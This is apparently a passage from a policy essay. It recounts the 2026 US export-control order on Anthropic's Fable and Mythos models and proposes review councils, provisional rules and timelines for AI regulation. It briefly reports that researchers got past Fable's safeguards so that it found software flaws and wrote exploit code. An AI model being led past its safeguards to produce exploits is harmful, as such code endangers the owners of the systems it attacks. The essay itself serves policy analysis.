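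The facts were unclear partly because, as Anthropic complained, the letter gave no details of the security concern. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. David Sacks said this enabled a cyber weapon to operate. He also said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it refused.

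Anthropic said that the flaws were minor and already known. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every other model the company tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and no independent check seems to have been published.

The order received very little formal review. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export-control office, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments would have had a say in an ordinary licence application. Kessler insisted that the order was based on an evaluation of the model's risks, and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce, as the office that does such evaluations. But according to *Five Questions the US Government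 Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026), the administration had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

The public and the courts could not do much either. The U.S. Code limits court challenges to these export controls and exempts them from the usual requirement to invite comments. An American legal-technology company that had lost access sued anyway on 23 June, asking a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The company dropped the case once access returned, as its law firm confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (Spencer Fane, 2026). Similarly, the D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed a challenge to the State Department's refusal of arms-export licences because the department had ended the policy before the judges could rule.

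Negotiation ended the June order. On 26 June, Commerce restored access to Mythos for a list of organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic says its new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding. On 30 June, Commerce withdrew the licence requirement. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of future models, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, as LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026)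 reports.

The order lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, which is the figure Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) gives. De Mooy counts 19, which is also right, because the public got Fable back on 1 July. The first organisations on Commerce's list could use Mythos again after 14 days. Other reports give approximate lengths, from "roughly 2.5 weeks" in S&P Global to a "roughly three-week freeze" in The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

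### What could a delaying body have added?

A power to delay rules would not have covered this order, because Commerce was using powers it claimed it already had. Even if the council could also delay orders against single models, doing so on 12 June would have been a gamble, because nobody outside the dispute could have known that evening whether Sacks or Anthropic was right about the danger. A three-week hold would have given attackers three weeks with the model if Sacks was right, or spared Anthropic's customers a pointless interruption if Anthropic was right.

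A standing council could have been more useful over the following days. The two sides disagreed about whether weaker models could do what Fable had done, which outsiders could test. Council members with security clearance, the Amazon report and access to half a dozen models might have answered that question within a week. They would have needed a right to see the evidence and a reporting deadline, but no power to delay.

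The council could also have acted earlier, if there had been a rule to examine. If Commerce had proposed in 2025 to treat access to a model as an export, a council with 90 days could have asked what evidence would justify cutting people off, and whether a company's own foreign engineers should lose access to the model they were supposed to fix. Anthropic and the government had to work out such questions in June 2026, while the model was off.

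### Provisional rules

The main alternative to a delay is a provisional rule, like the thirty-day emergency limits in MIRI's draft agreement. It binds companies while reviewers examine it, and lapses unless another body confirms it. An example with invented numbers shows when this works better than a delay. If each month without a rule does the public 10 units of harm, and mistakes in the rule would do 96 units over its two-year life, or 4 a month, then a three-month review allows 30 units of harm if it happens before the rule starts, but only 12 if the rule is already in force.

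The answer changes if most of the cost of a mistake comes at the start. If 60 of the 96 is equipment that companies must buy in the first week and can't resell, a provisional rule costs 60 immediately and another 4.5 over the next three months, so the delay is much cheaper. Provisional rules are therefore better suited to duties that companies can start and stop easily, such as pausing a release, than to duties that require them to build something.

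A legislature voting by simple majority, after receiving the council's findings, would be a better choice than the council to confirm provisional rules. The council should not have this role because, if a provisional rule lapsed whenever the council declined to confirm it, the council would have a veto over every emergency measure.

Officials may try to avoid that vote by reissuing the same rule each time it lapses. Italian governments used to do this with decree-laws, until Italy's Constitutional Court ruled in 1996 that they could not reissue a decree in substantially the same form without new grounds of urgency. An AI law could similarly let the regulator reissue a rule only if it has evidence it did not have the first time. De Mooy suggests a similar limit on the government's reviews of new models. She would set a maximum review period, after which the model would be released unless officials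 named a legal power to restrict it for longer and gave their reasons.

Officials may also declare emergencies too easily, since an emergency frees them from waiting. The urgency exception to the EU's standstill may be too narrow a model for AI, because it covers only unforeseeable dangers. It would be better to ask what officials have learned, when they learned it, and what could happen during an ordinary delay. The umpire could answer these questions within seven days and cancel the provisional rule if the emergency wasn't real.

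Requiring the measure to cover every model with the same ability would also help, because a regulator would think harder before restricting them all than before writing to a single company. Anthropic argued that the standard behind the June order, applied to everyone, would essentially halt new releases across the industry. If so, every developer would have resisted a general rule on those terms. A general rule would also have eased the suspicion, which Rozenshtein mentions, that the government was punishing a company it had already quarrelled with. The requirement would need an exception for a danger that existed in only one model.

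Some harm will happen before any review finishes. Universities, health systems and banks build their own services on frontier models, and De Mooy notes that they learned from the June order how suddenly officials could switch a model off. If a bank missed a security fix in those weeks, ending the order doesn't undo the harm. The law can reduce this harm by requiring the narrowest measure that deals with the danger, such as blocking one kind of request, and by letting hospitals and similar users keep access while their suppliers find a substitute. It can't remove all of it, so provisional rules should remain exceptional.

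### A tightening rule, day by day

Both sequences below use the council from the previous section, where three of the nine members can start a 21-day hold and five can extend it. The hold must end by day 90 if the rule tightens requirements, or by day 180 if it loosens them, counting from the day the regulator hands over its evidence. The umpire has seven days to rule on a complaint. In the first sequence, the regulator lowers the threshold for pre-release testing from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

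| Day | Who decides | Decision | Threshold in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Regulator | Adopts the lower threshold and hands over its evidence | 10²⁶ |
| 4 | Three council members | Start a 21-day hold | 10²⁶ |
| 25 | Five council members | Extend the hold to day 90, because the rule covers models that only generate video and a study of their risks is due on day 60 | 10²⁶ |
| 26 | Regulator | Asks the umpire to end the hold | 10²⁶ |
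| 33 | Umpire | Ends it for all models except the video ones, since the study concerns nothing else | 10²⁵, but 10²⁶ for video models |
| 60 | Council | Reports that the study found video models harmless and recommends exempting them | No change |
| 75 | Regulator | Accepts the exemption | No change |

A developer planning to release in the tenth week a chatbot trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have to test it first, unlike the developer in the opening example. If the regulator had rejected the exemption, the lower threshold would also have applied to video models from day 90.

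Suppose that on day 10, during the first hold, a test shows that a chatbot trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP can break into hospital networks. The regulator makes the lower threshold binding that day as a provisional rule for all models except the video ones. Three council members doubt the test and complain to the umpire, which must decide by day 17 whether the emergency is real. If the umpire decides it is, the provisional rule lasts until day 70, and the council keeps examining the permanent version. A simple majority of the legislature can vote before day 70 to keep the provisional rule until the permanent one starts. Without that vote, the old threshold returns on day 70 unless the council's hold has already ended.

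### A loosening rule, day by day

Here the regulator raises the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, because it thinks officials are wasting their time on harmless models.

| Day | Who decides | Decision | Threshold in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Regulator | Adopts the higher threshold and hands over its evidence | 10²⁵ |
| 10 | Three council members | Start a 21-day hold | 10²⁵ |
| 31 | Five council members | Extend the hold to day 180, to wait for tests of ten models between the two thresholds, due on day 120 | 10²⁵ |
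| 40 | Regulator | Complains to the umpire that the hold is too long | 10²⁵ |
| 47 | Umpire | Upholds the hold, because developers could publish the weights of untested models and nobody could recall them | 10²⁵ |
| 120 | Council | Reports that two of the ten models could help hackers | 10²⁵ |
| 130 | Regulator | Agrees to keep the testing duty for models with similar hacking abilities | 10²⁵ |
| 135 | Five council members | Lift the hold | 10²⁶, plus the duty for models with hacking abilities |

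The regulator could have refused to change anything on day 130. The higher threshold would then have taken effect as written on day 180, and the developers of the two models could have released them untested.

The regulator may also need to loosen a rule in an emergency. On day 50, criminals might start using a foreign model to attack hospitals, while a domestic model that could find the flaws they exploit is still waiting for its tests. The regulator could provisionally let named hospitals use the domestic model through its developer's servers until day 110, much as Commerce restored Mythos to a list of organisations. The developer could cut off that access if the exception lapsed. The regulator should not be able to let the developer publish the weights provisionally, because copies would still exist after the exception lapsed.
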